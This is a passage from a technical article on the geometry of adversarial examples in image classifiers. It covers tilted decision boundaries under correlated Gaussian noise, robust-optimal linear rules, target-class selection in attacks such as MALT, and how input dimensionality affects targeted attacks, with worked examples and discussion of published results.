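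Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such shared directions in LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images and kept the few directions with the largest average curvature. Random vectors built from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at one fifth of the length random noise needs to fool it on most of them. Vectors built only from directions perpendicular to the boundary, as the flat model would suggest, did not reach such rates. The strongly curved directions also overlapped with those of another architecture, which may explain why universal perturbations work on more than one network.

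The same boundaries were almost flat along random directions. This fits the good agreement between distance and noise in Ford and colleagues' plots, because random noise almost never has a large component along a few special directions. So the noise formula can work well even on a network whose boundary is strongly curved along the directions that matter to an attacker. LeNet has a shared direction, as the two-Gaussian model does, but the mechanism that makes this direction so damaging in the two-Gaussian model does not carry over to LeNet.

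Adversarial training further complicates the linear explanation. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 PGD steps to attack 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images that a small convolutional network had classified correctly, and measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients at consecutive steps. A two-class linear classifier would give a cosine of 1 throughout. With ordinary training, the cosine was moderate at first and fell during the attack, and most images changed label at the first step. The adversarially trained versions differed as follows, with perturbation budgets in the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1.

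| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | First-step cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.20 |

The version that was far more robust at the larger budget had the less stable gradient. A stable gradient therefore neither causes the vulnerability nor shows that it has gone. However, the cosine is an imperfect measure of linearity. Durgule suggests that training with the larger budget flattens the loss around each image, and where the gradient is small, a tiny change in the function can change its direction a lot. With ten classes, the gradient of the loss can also change direction even when the scores are exactly linear, because the weight it gives to each wrong class changes along the path. The experiment covers one small architecture on one dataset, so the numbers may differ for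 larger networks.

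## Correlated noise and the tilted decision boundary

When the noise is the same in every direction, the best weight vector points along μ, and the shortest attack moves an input straight towards the other class. But neighbouring pixels in an image usually have similar brightness, so images vary a lot in broad patterns of light and dark and very little in fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Bayes-optimal rule w = Σ⁻¹μ divides the signal in each direction by the noise variance there, so it can put most of its weight on a direction where the class means barely differ, if the noise there is small enough.

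### Two coordinates with unequal noise

Suppose class +1 has mean 2 in the first coordinate and 0.02 in the second, and class −1 has the opposite means. The noise is independent, with standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The two coordinates are equally informative, because each mean lies two standard deviations from zero. But the weights are very unequal:

w = (2/1², 0.02/0.01²) = (2, 200).

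The table compares this rule with the one whose weight vector points along μ, which in effect uses only the first coordinate.

| | Bayes-optimal, w = (2, 200) | Along μ, w = (2, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| ℓ2 distance from class mean to boundary | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| Angle between w and μ | 89° | 0° |
| Robust error, ℓ2 budget 0.02 | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| Robust error, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 99.999% | 2.9% |

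The Bayes-optimal rule makes a tenth as many errors on clean inputs, but its boundary is fifty times closer to the class means.

The shortest attack on the mean of class +1 covers only 1% of the distance between the class means. It changes the first coordinate by −0.0004 and the second by −0.04. The second coordinate moves four standard deviations, from 0.02 to −0.02, a value typical of class −1. The first coordinate still favours class +1 as strongly as before, so the two pieces of evidence cancel.

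The correlated-noise model is closer to the perturbed panda than the equal-noise model was, because the large, visible difference between the classes remains after the attack. By the error-region definition, however, the Bayes-optimal rule still classifies the perturbed input correctly, as it did with equal noise. A person who notices only large differences will disagree with the classifier because they ignore the second coordinate.

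### Why the perturbation looks like static

Rotating the axes turns correlated noise into independent noise of unequal size. Suppose the two coordinates of the example are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, where a and b are the brightnesses of two neighbouring pixels. The noise in each pixel then has a standard deviation of 0.71, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9998. In class +1, the first pixel has mean 1.428 and the second 1.400.

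The attack darkens the first pixel by 0.029 and brightens the second by 0.028, so the first goes from slightly brighter than the second to slightly darker. Over a whole image, changes like this alternate between neighbouring pixels and look like static to people. But the data have almost no noise in the directions of these changes, so even a tiny change there counts as strong evidence about the class.

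### How far a boundary can tilt

Tanay and Griffin described this geometry in 2016 as boundary tilting. They compared each linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose mean is closer and so has its weight vector along μ. The tilting angle θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed that with classes of equal size the average distance from the training points to the boundary, counting misclassified points as negative, is

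½ ‖difference of the class means‖ cos θ.

In the two-Gaussian model, this distance is ‖μ‖ cos θ. In the example, ‖μ‖ = 2 and cos θ = 0.02, so the distance is 0.04.

A boundary can tilt a long way without much effect on accuracy. Suppose the data form one Gaussian cloud centred on the boundary, with variance 1 in one direction and variance v in another. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction, from angle α to angle β, changes the predicted label of a share

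(1/π) [arctan(√v tan β) − arctan(√v tan α)]

of the points. For v = 10⁻⁶, tilting from 9° to 81° relabels only 0.2% of them. If the class means do not differ in the second direction, the same tilt cuts the average distance to the boundary to about a sixth.

### When tilting is overfitting and when it is optimal

A tilt can be the best use of the data, as in the two-coordinate example, where it reduces the clean error from 2.3% to 0.23%. It can also come from overfitting. If we add a third coordinate with no signal and a noise standard deviation of 0.001, its weight is zero with unlimited data. But if chance patterns in a small training set give it a weight of 1,000, the clean error rises only to 0.38%, while the distance to the boundary falls from 0.04 to 0.008. This second kind of tilt has no benefit, and better training could remove it.

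Tanay and Griffin thought overfitting was the main cause of strong adversarial examples. They trained linear support vector machines to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST and varied the strength of ℓ2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of w. The tilting angle rose from 4° with the strongest penalty to 83° with the weakest. The test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. With the weakest penalties, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

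They found the same on the half-image problem after replacing 5% of the images with random noise. The boundary tilted by 3° with regularisation and by 87° without it. The larger tilt fitted every noise image, and the perturbations that fooled the classifier became barely visible static. A linear classifier can therefore have adversarial examples that resemble those of a deep network.

The 2018 paper explains that the penalty limits the tilt by keeping ‖w‖ small. A point's score is its distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, so when ‖w‖ is small, the loss falls almost linearly with distance for every training point. Training then maximises the average distance, and w ends up pointing along μ. When ‖w‖ is large, only misclassified points add much to the loss, and training tilts the boundary to fit the last few of them.

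To see whether this helps a neural network, Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet on MNIST with weight decay (the equivalent penalty for networks) of either 0.0001 or 0.1. The larger value lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. When they attacked one example of each digit, fooling the more strongly regularised network also took larger perturbations, which looked more meaningful to people. The test was small, and they report that weight decay helped less as networks became more nonlinear.

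One of their results from 2016 fits the overfitting explanation poorly. They scaled each pixel to unit variance before training and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. The boundary tilted by about 86°, yet the test error was 1.2%, slightly lower than without the scaling. They counted this as overfitting that the penalty had failed to prevent. But if the noise is independent between pixels, the nearest-centroid rule for the scaled pixels has weight vector Σ⁻¹μ in the original pixels. Even an extremely strong penalty would then leave the tilt in place, and the tilt would be optimal.

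Evidence from deep networks also suggests that overfitting is not the only cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images whose only useful link to their labels was an adversarial perturbation. These networks still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so at least some adversarial directions must carry real information about the class.

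### The best rule against an ℓ2 attacker

More data cannot remove a tilt that is optimal for clean accuracy. To find the best rule for robust accuracy instead, one minimises the robust error, which means maximising

(w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw).

The length of w does not affect the predictions, so one can choose it to simplify the result. Setting the derivative to zero then gives μ − εw/‖w‖ = Σw. Writing τ for ε/‖w‖ and solving for w gives

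w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε.

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) states the formula in this form as a step towards a theorem about transformers, and credits closely related results to Bhagoji and colleagues and to Dan and colleagues. The formula holds for budgets smaller than ‖μ‖, and no classifier, linear or not, has a lower robust error. τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget.

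In the two-coordinate example, the formula gives the following rules.

| ℓ2 budget | τ | w | Angle with μ | Clean error | Robust error | Robust error of the rule (2, 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 200) | 89° | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | (2.0, 100) | 88° | 0.36% | 1.27% | 1.69% |
| 0.02 | 0.0027 | (2.0, 7.2) | 74° | 1.92% | 2.30% | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | (1.9, 0.39) | 11° | 2.25% | 2.86% | 99.999% |

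Most of the change happens around a budget of 0.02, the size of the signal in the second coordinate. An attacker with a smaller budget can only weaken that signal, so the coordinate remains worth using. An attacker with a larger budget can reverse the signal, so the best rule nearly ignores the coordinate. Its clean error then rises almost to that of the rule along μ, an example of the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

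Kumano points out that τ acts as an ℓ2 penalty. The robust rule minimises half the variance of the score, minus its mean, plus (τ/2)‖w‖², where a positive score favours the correct class. Tanay and Griffin used this penalty against overfitting, but it is also the right response to an ℓ2 attacker when there is no overfitting.

Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance τ to every coordinate of the training inputs changes the covariance from Σ to Σ + τI, so by the formula, the Bayes-optimal rule for the noisy data is exactly the robust rule. For a budget of 0.02, the required noise has a standard deviation of 0.052. In the two-Gaussian model, noise of the right strength therefore does as well as adversarial training. This conclusion does not carry over well to image networks, which gain moderate robustness at best from training on noise.

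### The data's metric and the attacker's norm

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a learner that instead fits the two-Gaussian model's mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then classifies with the resulting Σ⁻¹μ. The attacker moves each input to make it as improbable as possible under its own class.

They trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. Under the fitted Gaussian, the size of a displacement v is its Mahalanobis length, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is measured in units of the noise. The attacker's budget limits its ordinary length. In the example, a step of 0.04 along either coordinate uses the same amount of the budget, but its Mahalanobis length is 0.04 along the first and 4 along the second.

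Their first theorem gives the damage when the attacker pays a penalty instead of having a fixed budget. (The theorem prints the penalty as C times the length of the perturbation, but the proof needs the squared length.) Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the average loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A direction with noise variance σ² contributes (1 + 1/(Cσ² − 1))² − 1. With C = 20,000 in the example, the second coordinate contributes 3 and the first only 0.0001. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the noise is equal in all directions, because the two measures of length then agree up to scale.

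This theorem describes the fitted density more than the classifier, since the mean μ does not appear in the formula. If the classes differed only in the first coordinate, the classifier would not use the second, and no change to the second could change its prediction, yet the formula would still give the same damage.

The second theorem describes what the learner fits when the attacker perturbs the training data. The fitted mean is still μ, and the fitted covariance is

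Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²).

The budget determines λ, which falls as the budget grows. To see where the formula comes from, take one direction with noise standard deviation σ and fitted variance s. The worst perturbation moves an input away from its class mean by 1/(λs − 1) times its existing deviation. This stretches the data by a factor of λs/(λs − 1), and the best fit has to match the stretched data:

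s = σ² (λs/(λs − 1))².

Solving this gives √s = ½(σ + √(σ² + 4/λ)), and squaring gives the formula. A direction with little noise gains proportionally the most variance, so it loses the most weight. Ilyas and colleagues prove the theorem for budgets below some limit and for a slightly relaxed problem, in which the attacker applies one linear map to all inputs and must meet the budget only on average. The relaxation makes no difference as the dimension tends to infinity. They also show that adversarial training by gradient descent leads to the same solution.

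With a budget of 0.02 in the example, λ is about 1,670 and the fitted standard deviations are 1.0006 and 0.03. The resulting maximum-likelihood rule is w = (2.0, 22), compared with (2.0, 7.2) for the robust-optimal rule. They differ because the maximum-likelihood rule assumes an attacker who wants an input to look improbable, while the robust-optimal rule assumes one who wants it misclassified. The first attacker pushes an input away from its own class mean, which moves it further from the boundary as often as closer to it. The difference matters little here, since the maximum-likelihood rule has a robust error of 2.35% and the robust-optimal rule 2.30%.

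### Why robust training aligns the gradient with μ

The gradient of a linear score with respect to the input is w. The third theorem of Ilyas and colleagues concerns the angle between this gradient and μ. Let κ be the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. Over all possible means, the smallest cosine between Σ⁻¹μ and μ is

2√κ / (1 + κ).

Robust fitting makes the variances more equal, which lowers κ and raises the minimum cosine. In the two-coordinate example, κ is 10,000 and the minimum is 0.02, which the example's means attain exactly. Robust fitting with a budget of 0.02 lowers κ to about 1,100 and raises the minimum to 0.06, while the cosine for the example's means rises to 0.10.

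The theorem compares only the worst cases, which can occur at different means. For the robust-optimal rule, a short calculation shows that the alignment improves for every μ. Let pᵢ be the share of ‖μ‖² in the i-th noise direction, let Yᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ), and write E for the average with weights pᵢ. The squared cosine between (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ and μ is E[Y]²/E[Y²]. As τ grows, its logarithm changes at the rate

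2(E[Y³]/E[Y²] − E[Y²]/E[Y]),

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this is never negative. So a larger ℓ2 budget never turns the best rule away from μ, and turns it closer unless the two already line up.

### Do attacks on networks use quiet directions?

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) reports the closest test on networks. In the image datasets it examines, including Fashion-MNIST, a few components contain most of the images' spectral energy, so the images lie close to a low-rank set. The experiment compares perturbations that stay within this dominant structure with perturbations that leave it, at equal energy before clipping. Networks with batch normalisation (layers that rescale signals using statistics of the current batch) amplified the perturbations that leave the structure more.

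This is what the tilted boundary predicts, with two reservations. First, the low-rank structure describes where the images have their energy, which is related to Σ but also includes the differences between classes. Second, a network's strong response to a direction does not show that the shortest attack lies along it.

Successful attacks can also use directions in which images vary a lot. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that sees only the predicted label. It builds a starting direction from the variance of clean images at each frequency and includes a step that confines the perturbation to low frequencies, where natural images vary most. This counts against the claim that attacks have to use low-variance directions. But an attacker who sees only labels needs a direction that can be found with few queries, and the perturbation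 along it may be much larger than the smallest one that would work.

In the MNIST experiment on 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin sorted the directions perpendicular to the difference of the class means into 27 groups by variance and measured the classifier's weight in each group. At the most accurate setting, the weight was roughly proportional to the data's standard deviation, so the highest-variance directions had the most weight. Low-variance directions began to dominate only when the classifier overfitted. Directions with no variance never received weight, since they cannot help fit the training data.

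This result is the opposite of the two-coordinate example, and the formula for w explains both. A low-variance direction gets a large weight only if its signal is large relative to its noise variance. In the example, reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces the signal a hundredfold and the variance ten-thousandfold. For these digits, the signal that a linear classifier can learn from the training set seems to shrink faster than the variance. Low variance alone therefore does not make a direction useful to an attacker.

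### Do robust networks have better-aligned gradients?

The evidence is mostly visual. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows input gradients of face-recognition networks during model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct a person's face from the network. For two people and two stages of the attack, the gradients of the adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The paper also cites earlier work in which training a network directly for perceptually aligned gradients made it more robust. In the two-Gaussian model, we would expect greater robustness to go with better-aligned gradients and vice versa, because the average distance to the boundary is ‖μ‖ cos θ.

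But a gradient that looks like a face does not necessarily make a small angle with the difference between two class means, and the theorem is about that angle. For varied photographs, the mean of a class is also a blur and may be a poor standard of comparison.

A comparison between standard and robust networks should use the gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two class scores, rather than the gradient of a single score. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the input to every class score. This changes the gradient of each score, but not the predicted probabilities, the gradient of the loss, or the gradient of the difference between two scores.

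A network with better-looking gradients also does not necessarily draw its boundaries where people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, on controversial stimuli, which are images that different models classify differently. The stimuli were made with an image generator so that they looked natural. In earlier work by Golan and colleagues, people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network rather than a standard one. In the new test, the robust networks' boundaries still differed markedly from people's. The direction of w fixes the whole boundary in the two-Gaussian model with balanced classes, but a deep network's gradient at one image gives little information about where the boundary runs elsewhere.

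## Choosing a target among many classes

With more than two classes, a targeted perturbation usually has to be longer than an untargeted one, because an untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class is nearest. The Gaussian model extends easily to many classes and gives the length of both perturbations.

### Ten Gaussian classes

Suppose there are K equally common classes, class k has mean μₖ, and all classes share the covariance Σ. The quadratic terms cancel as before, so the Bayes-optimal classifier gives each class a linear score,

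sₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, with wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = −½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ,

and predicts the class with the highest score. If it predicts class l for an input x, then class j draws level with class l on a flat boundary perpendicular to w_l − w_j. The ℓ2 distance to that boundary is

D_j = (s_l(x) − s_j(x)) / ‖w_l − w_j‖.

The smallest D_j is the exact length of the best untargeted attack. No third class can overtake class l within a shorter distance, because its boundary with class l is at least as far away.

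For a targeted attack, D_j is only a lower bound on the distance required, because class j must score higher than every other class, not just class l. Suppose three classes lie on a line, with means −10, 0 and 10 and equal noise, and the input is at −10. The first and third classes score equally at 0, a distance of 10 from the input. But the middle class scores highest there, and the third class scores highest only beyond 5, so the attacker must move the input by 15.

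A worked example (a direct calculation, not a published result) shows what a chosen target costs when no class stands in the way. Let there be ten classes whose means are orthogonal and have length 10, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Any two means are 10√2 = 14.1 apart. If z_l and z_j are the input's noise along the two means, then

D_j = (10 + z_l − z_j)/√2.

The average target is therefore 7.1 away. The largest of nine independent standard Gaussian variables averages 1.49, so the nearest class is on average (10 − 1.49)/√2 = 6.0 away. The other classes do not interfere, because where classes l and j tie, the input's coordinate is about 5 along each of their means and typically between −2 and 2 along the other means.

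| Classes | Length of each mean | Distance to average target | Distance to nearest class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 1.02 |

Adding classes brings the nearest one closer but leaves the average target at the same distance. The number of input coordinates does not matter in itself, since coordinates of pure noise change neither distance. If new coordinates add signal, though, the class means grow longer and the ratio of the average distance to the nearest falls towards 1. This depends on the means being equally far apart. If cats are closer to dogs than to trucks, turning a cat into a truck takes a larger perturbation than turning it into a dog, however strong the signal becomes.

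### Ranking targets by distance

Attackers often target the incorrect classes with the highest scores, but the formula for D_j shows that a lower-scoring class can have a closer boundary. Take two coordinates with noise of standard deviation 1 and 0.01, as in the tilted-boundary example, and an input at the mean of its class, (0, 0). Class A has mean (4, 0) and class B has mean (0, 0.05). The score gap is 8 for A and 12.5 for B, so the classifier assigns A about 90 times the probability of B. But the gap to B closes much faster as the input moves, because ‖w_l − w_j‖ is 500 for B and 4 for A. The boundary with B is therefore only 0.025 away, compared with 2 for A.

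Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, turned this formula into an attack on deep networks. They prove that the formula picks the best target when the scores are linear, although the printed lemma has the sign of the gap reversed. For a network, they replace the weight vectors with the gradients of the scores at the input. MALT takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, ranks them by D_j and targets the first nine with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically.

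AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard of robust networks, includes two that target the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On four CIFAR-100 networks and five ImageNet networks from the leaderboard, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and sometimes on a few more. The measured robust accuracy was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower with MALT, for example 59.84% instead of 59.90% for one ImageNet network. MALT was also about five times as fast on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. For one ImageNet image, the target class that worked had only the 52nd highest score.

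MALT is faster mostly because it leaves out AutoAttack's attacks other than targeted APGD. It needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 9,727. Targeted APGD accounts for only 1,800 of AutoAttack's passes, so MALT's ranking adds 100 passes and makes the other attacks unnecessary. Melamed and colleagues also compared the two rankings directly on one ImageNet network. MALT's first choice succeeded more often than the highest-scoring class did, and its nine targets together fooled more images. The ranking might improve with a different norm, because the lemma concerns ℓ2 perturbations and both benchmarks limit the ℓ∞ norm. For an ℓ∞ limit, the gap should be divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients.

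For a network, the ranking relies on the network being roughly linear near the input. Melamed and colleagues call the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial examples the mesoscopic scale. A ReLU network is exactly linear over much shorter distances and far from linear over much longer ones. To test linearity at the mesoscopic scale, they moved from each test image to the edge of the budget in 100 small steps and measured how much the gradient had changed relative to its original length. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. When they moved along the gradient, it changed little at each step, but the changes added up to about the same total on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many coordinates.

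This is decent evidence for near-linearity, but it comes from robust networks at small budgets. In Durgule's Fashion-MNIST experiment, which used budgets several times larger, the gradient of one adversarially trained network was much less stable. MALT also doesn't require full linearity, since its ranking remains useful as long as the order of the distances stays the same.

Melamed and colleagues also prove near-linearity for trained two-layer networks when all the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, which have no component outside the subspace. The weights' components outside the subspace therefore keep their random starting values, and the gradient there barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine differs because it gave no weight to directions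 in which the data had no variance. The proof assumes a smooth activation function whose slope never falls below some positive value, which excludes ReLUs.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) considers how attackers who can query a network but not see its gradients can choose a target class. An untargeted attack that only lowers the probability of the true class can drift from one wrong class to another and waste queries. Aiming at a fixed class prevents this drift, but the attacker has to know which class to choose. A loss based on the gap between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class also prevents it, but this loss identifies the nearest wrong class by score rather than by D_j.

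### The cost of a chosen target in high dimension

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) prove, under assumptions quite different from those of the Gaussian model, that the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen target class becomes negligible as the number of pixels grows.

The inputs lie in a cube, with n pixel values between 0 and 1. The proof uses concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set that is not too small. If a set fills at least half the cube, then at most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies farther than ε from it in ℓ2 distance. For ε = 2, that fraction is about four in a million. This distance is small compared with the diagonal of the cube, which is about 111 long when there are 12,288 coordinates.

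The region that a classifier assigns to the target class may fill much less than half the cube. Suppose it fills at least a share V₀. Expanding it by

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to make it fill half, and a further expansion by ε reaches all but e^(−πε²) of the cube. If the density of the source class is never more than U times the uniform density, at most a share U·e^(−πε²) of that class remains out of reach. A targeted attack therefore needs a length of ε + ε₀ where an untargeted one needs about ε. The extra length ε₀ does not depend on n. It is 0.86 for a region that fills a tenth of the cube and 1.48 for one that fills a thousandth.

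Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure perturbations by their mean squared error (MSE), the squared length divided by n. At an MSE of 0.0001, a perturbation of a 64 × 64 colour image has length 1.1, and adding 0.86 to that length multiplies the MSE by 3.1. At 400 × 400 pixels, the same MSE corresponds to a length of 6.9, and adding 0.86 multiplies it by only 1.26. The relative increase in MSE vanishes as n grows because a fixed MSE allows a longer perturbation. If the length needed for an untargeted attack did not grow with n, the relative increase would stay the same.

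The theorem assumes that U stays bounded and that V₀ does not shrink as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that an accurate classifier has to give each class a non-negligible share of the cube. But accuracy depends only on the inputs that occur as data. If those fill a tiny part of the cube, accuracy places almost no constraint on how the classifier divides the rest.

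### Real classes fill too little of the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, had proved the untargeted version. If a classifier assigns at most half the cube to a class, then a random input from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected the exponent, which the original theorem states as −2πε².) The result covers every classifier, but it gives no guarantee when U is huge, and U is at least 1/V for a class that fills only a share V of the cube. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that natural images might all lie near the centre of a high-dimensional region, even though most of the region's points lie near its boundary.

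Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much space real classes fill by drawing a box around the images of each class, aligned with the principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance in turn. For Food-30, a set of photographs of 30 dishes, the sides of the average class's box at 64 × 64 pixels had a geometric mean of 0.22. Over 12,288 dimensions, that gives a volume of about e^(−18,800). For the theorem to guarantee anything about such a class, ε would have to be about 77, a typical change of 0.7 to every pixel value. The attacks they ran on these images needed perturbations of length about 2.

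The boxes also got narrower at higher resolutions. For VegSeed, a set of photographs of vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the sides fell from 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 × 96. These volumes are rough estimates because the images used to compute them are a poor sample of each class. The method needs more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 flipped, rotated, cropped or compressed images per class from a few hundred or few thousand originals. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off, since at an MSE of 0.0001 the theorem requires sides that average more than 0.999.

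In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that small volume is also necessary for robustness. If a classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of length ε, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks like e^(−nε), where n is the input dimension. They call such a class concentrated, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localised to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. The proof uses the fact that points safe from the attack must lie more than ε inside their class's region. In high dimension, cutting a layer of thickness ε off a region removes almost all its volume. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, with ε = 0.01, at most e^(−31) of the ball's volume can remain.

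Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues show that localisation is enough when the classes are also well separated, meaning that few inputs of one class lie within 2ε of the sets where the others are localised. In their example on a high-dimensional sphere, one class is concentrated towards the centre of a small cap and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at the edge of the cap separates them robustly, although Shafahi and colleagues' bound would seem to cast doubt on the robustness of any classifier that ignores this concentration. Nobody has verified the separation condition for natural images, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check.

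So the theorem does not explain why a small perturbation might be enough to move a real image into a chosen class. Its failure also does not mean that real images are safe, because Gaussian classes with little noise are localised too, and an attacker can still cross the boundary halfway between their means.

### What 192 networks showed

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured the effect of resolution directly. Besides Food-30 and VegSeed, they used ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made a picture. They reduced large originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, so that the content stayed the same. For each dataset and resolution, they trained four architectures with four treatments (no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising of the input), for a total of 192 networks. For each network, they found the MSE at which a PGD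 attack fooled 90% of the correctly classified images.

This MSE fell as resolution rose. The next table shows the most robust network at each resolution. The lengths are √(n × MSE), with n = 12,288 at the lowest resolution and 480,000 at the highest.

| Dataset | Fall in MSE from 64 to 400 pixels | Length at 64 pixels | Length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
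| ResynthDB | 22-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension increases, which is true per pixel. However, the total length of the perturbation grew on all three datasets, because the number of pixels rose 39-fold, more than the MSE fell.

Shafahi and colleagues prove that replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies multiplies the ℓ2 length needed to fool every possible classifier by b, which leaves the MSE unchanged. Enlarging images this way from 64 to 400 pixels would multiply the length by 6.25. On Food-30 the length grew only 2.6-fold, so the networks became more vulnerable than enlargement alone would make them.

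In the Gaussian model, a fixed signal per coordinate would keep the MSE constant, and a fixed total signal would make it fall 39-fold. The observed falls lie between these two predictions, as we would expect if finer images add some usable signal, but less than in proportion to their pixels. This explanation does not require concentration of measure. It also fits a comparison by Shafahi and colleagues between CIFAR-10 and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. The two have almost the same number of coordinates, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

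Some networks did not follow the pattern of the most robust ones. The total length grew for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence on Food-30, but shrank for seven of the 16 on ResynthDB. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, the MSE fell about 340-fold, which means the length shrank to a third. This may be because telling generators apart depends on faint traces that are easy to erase. One of the four architectures, built on the image encoder CLIP, resizes every input to 224 × 224 pixels, so raising the input resolution does not give that network more inputs.

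Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the ratio of the MSE needed for 90% success with a targeted attack to the MSE for an untargeted attack, again for the most robust network at each resolution.

| Dataset and target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average target | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30, average target | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
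| Food-30, hardest target | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, average target | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Targeting a chosen class is feasible in every case. These are ratios of squared length, so even the hardest target needs a perturbation at most about 2.5 times as long as an untargeted one, and the average target needs one 1.5 to 2 times as long. The evidence that the ratios shrink as dimension grows is weaker. They shrank on two datasets, but on ResynthDB they were at least as high at 400 pixels as at 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. On VegSeed and ResynthDB, the most robust network also changes between resolutions, so the comparison mixes the effects of resolution and architecture.

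Only the Food-30 measurements use the same kind of network at every resolution, an adversarially trained ResNet50. In these measurements, the average target's extra length rose from 1.7 at the lowest resolution to 3.2 at the highest, and the ratio fell only because the untargeted length grew faster. The theorem's proof treats the extra length as constant, so the measurements match the theorem's conclusion but not the proof's explanation for it.

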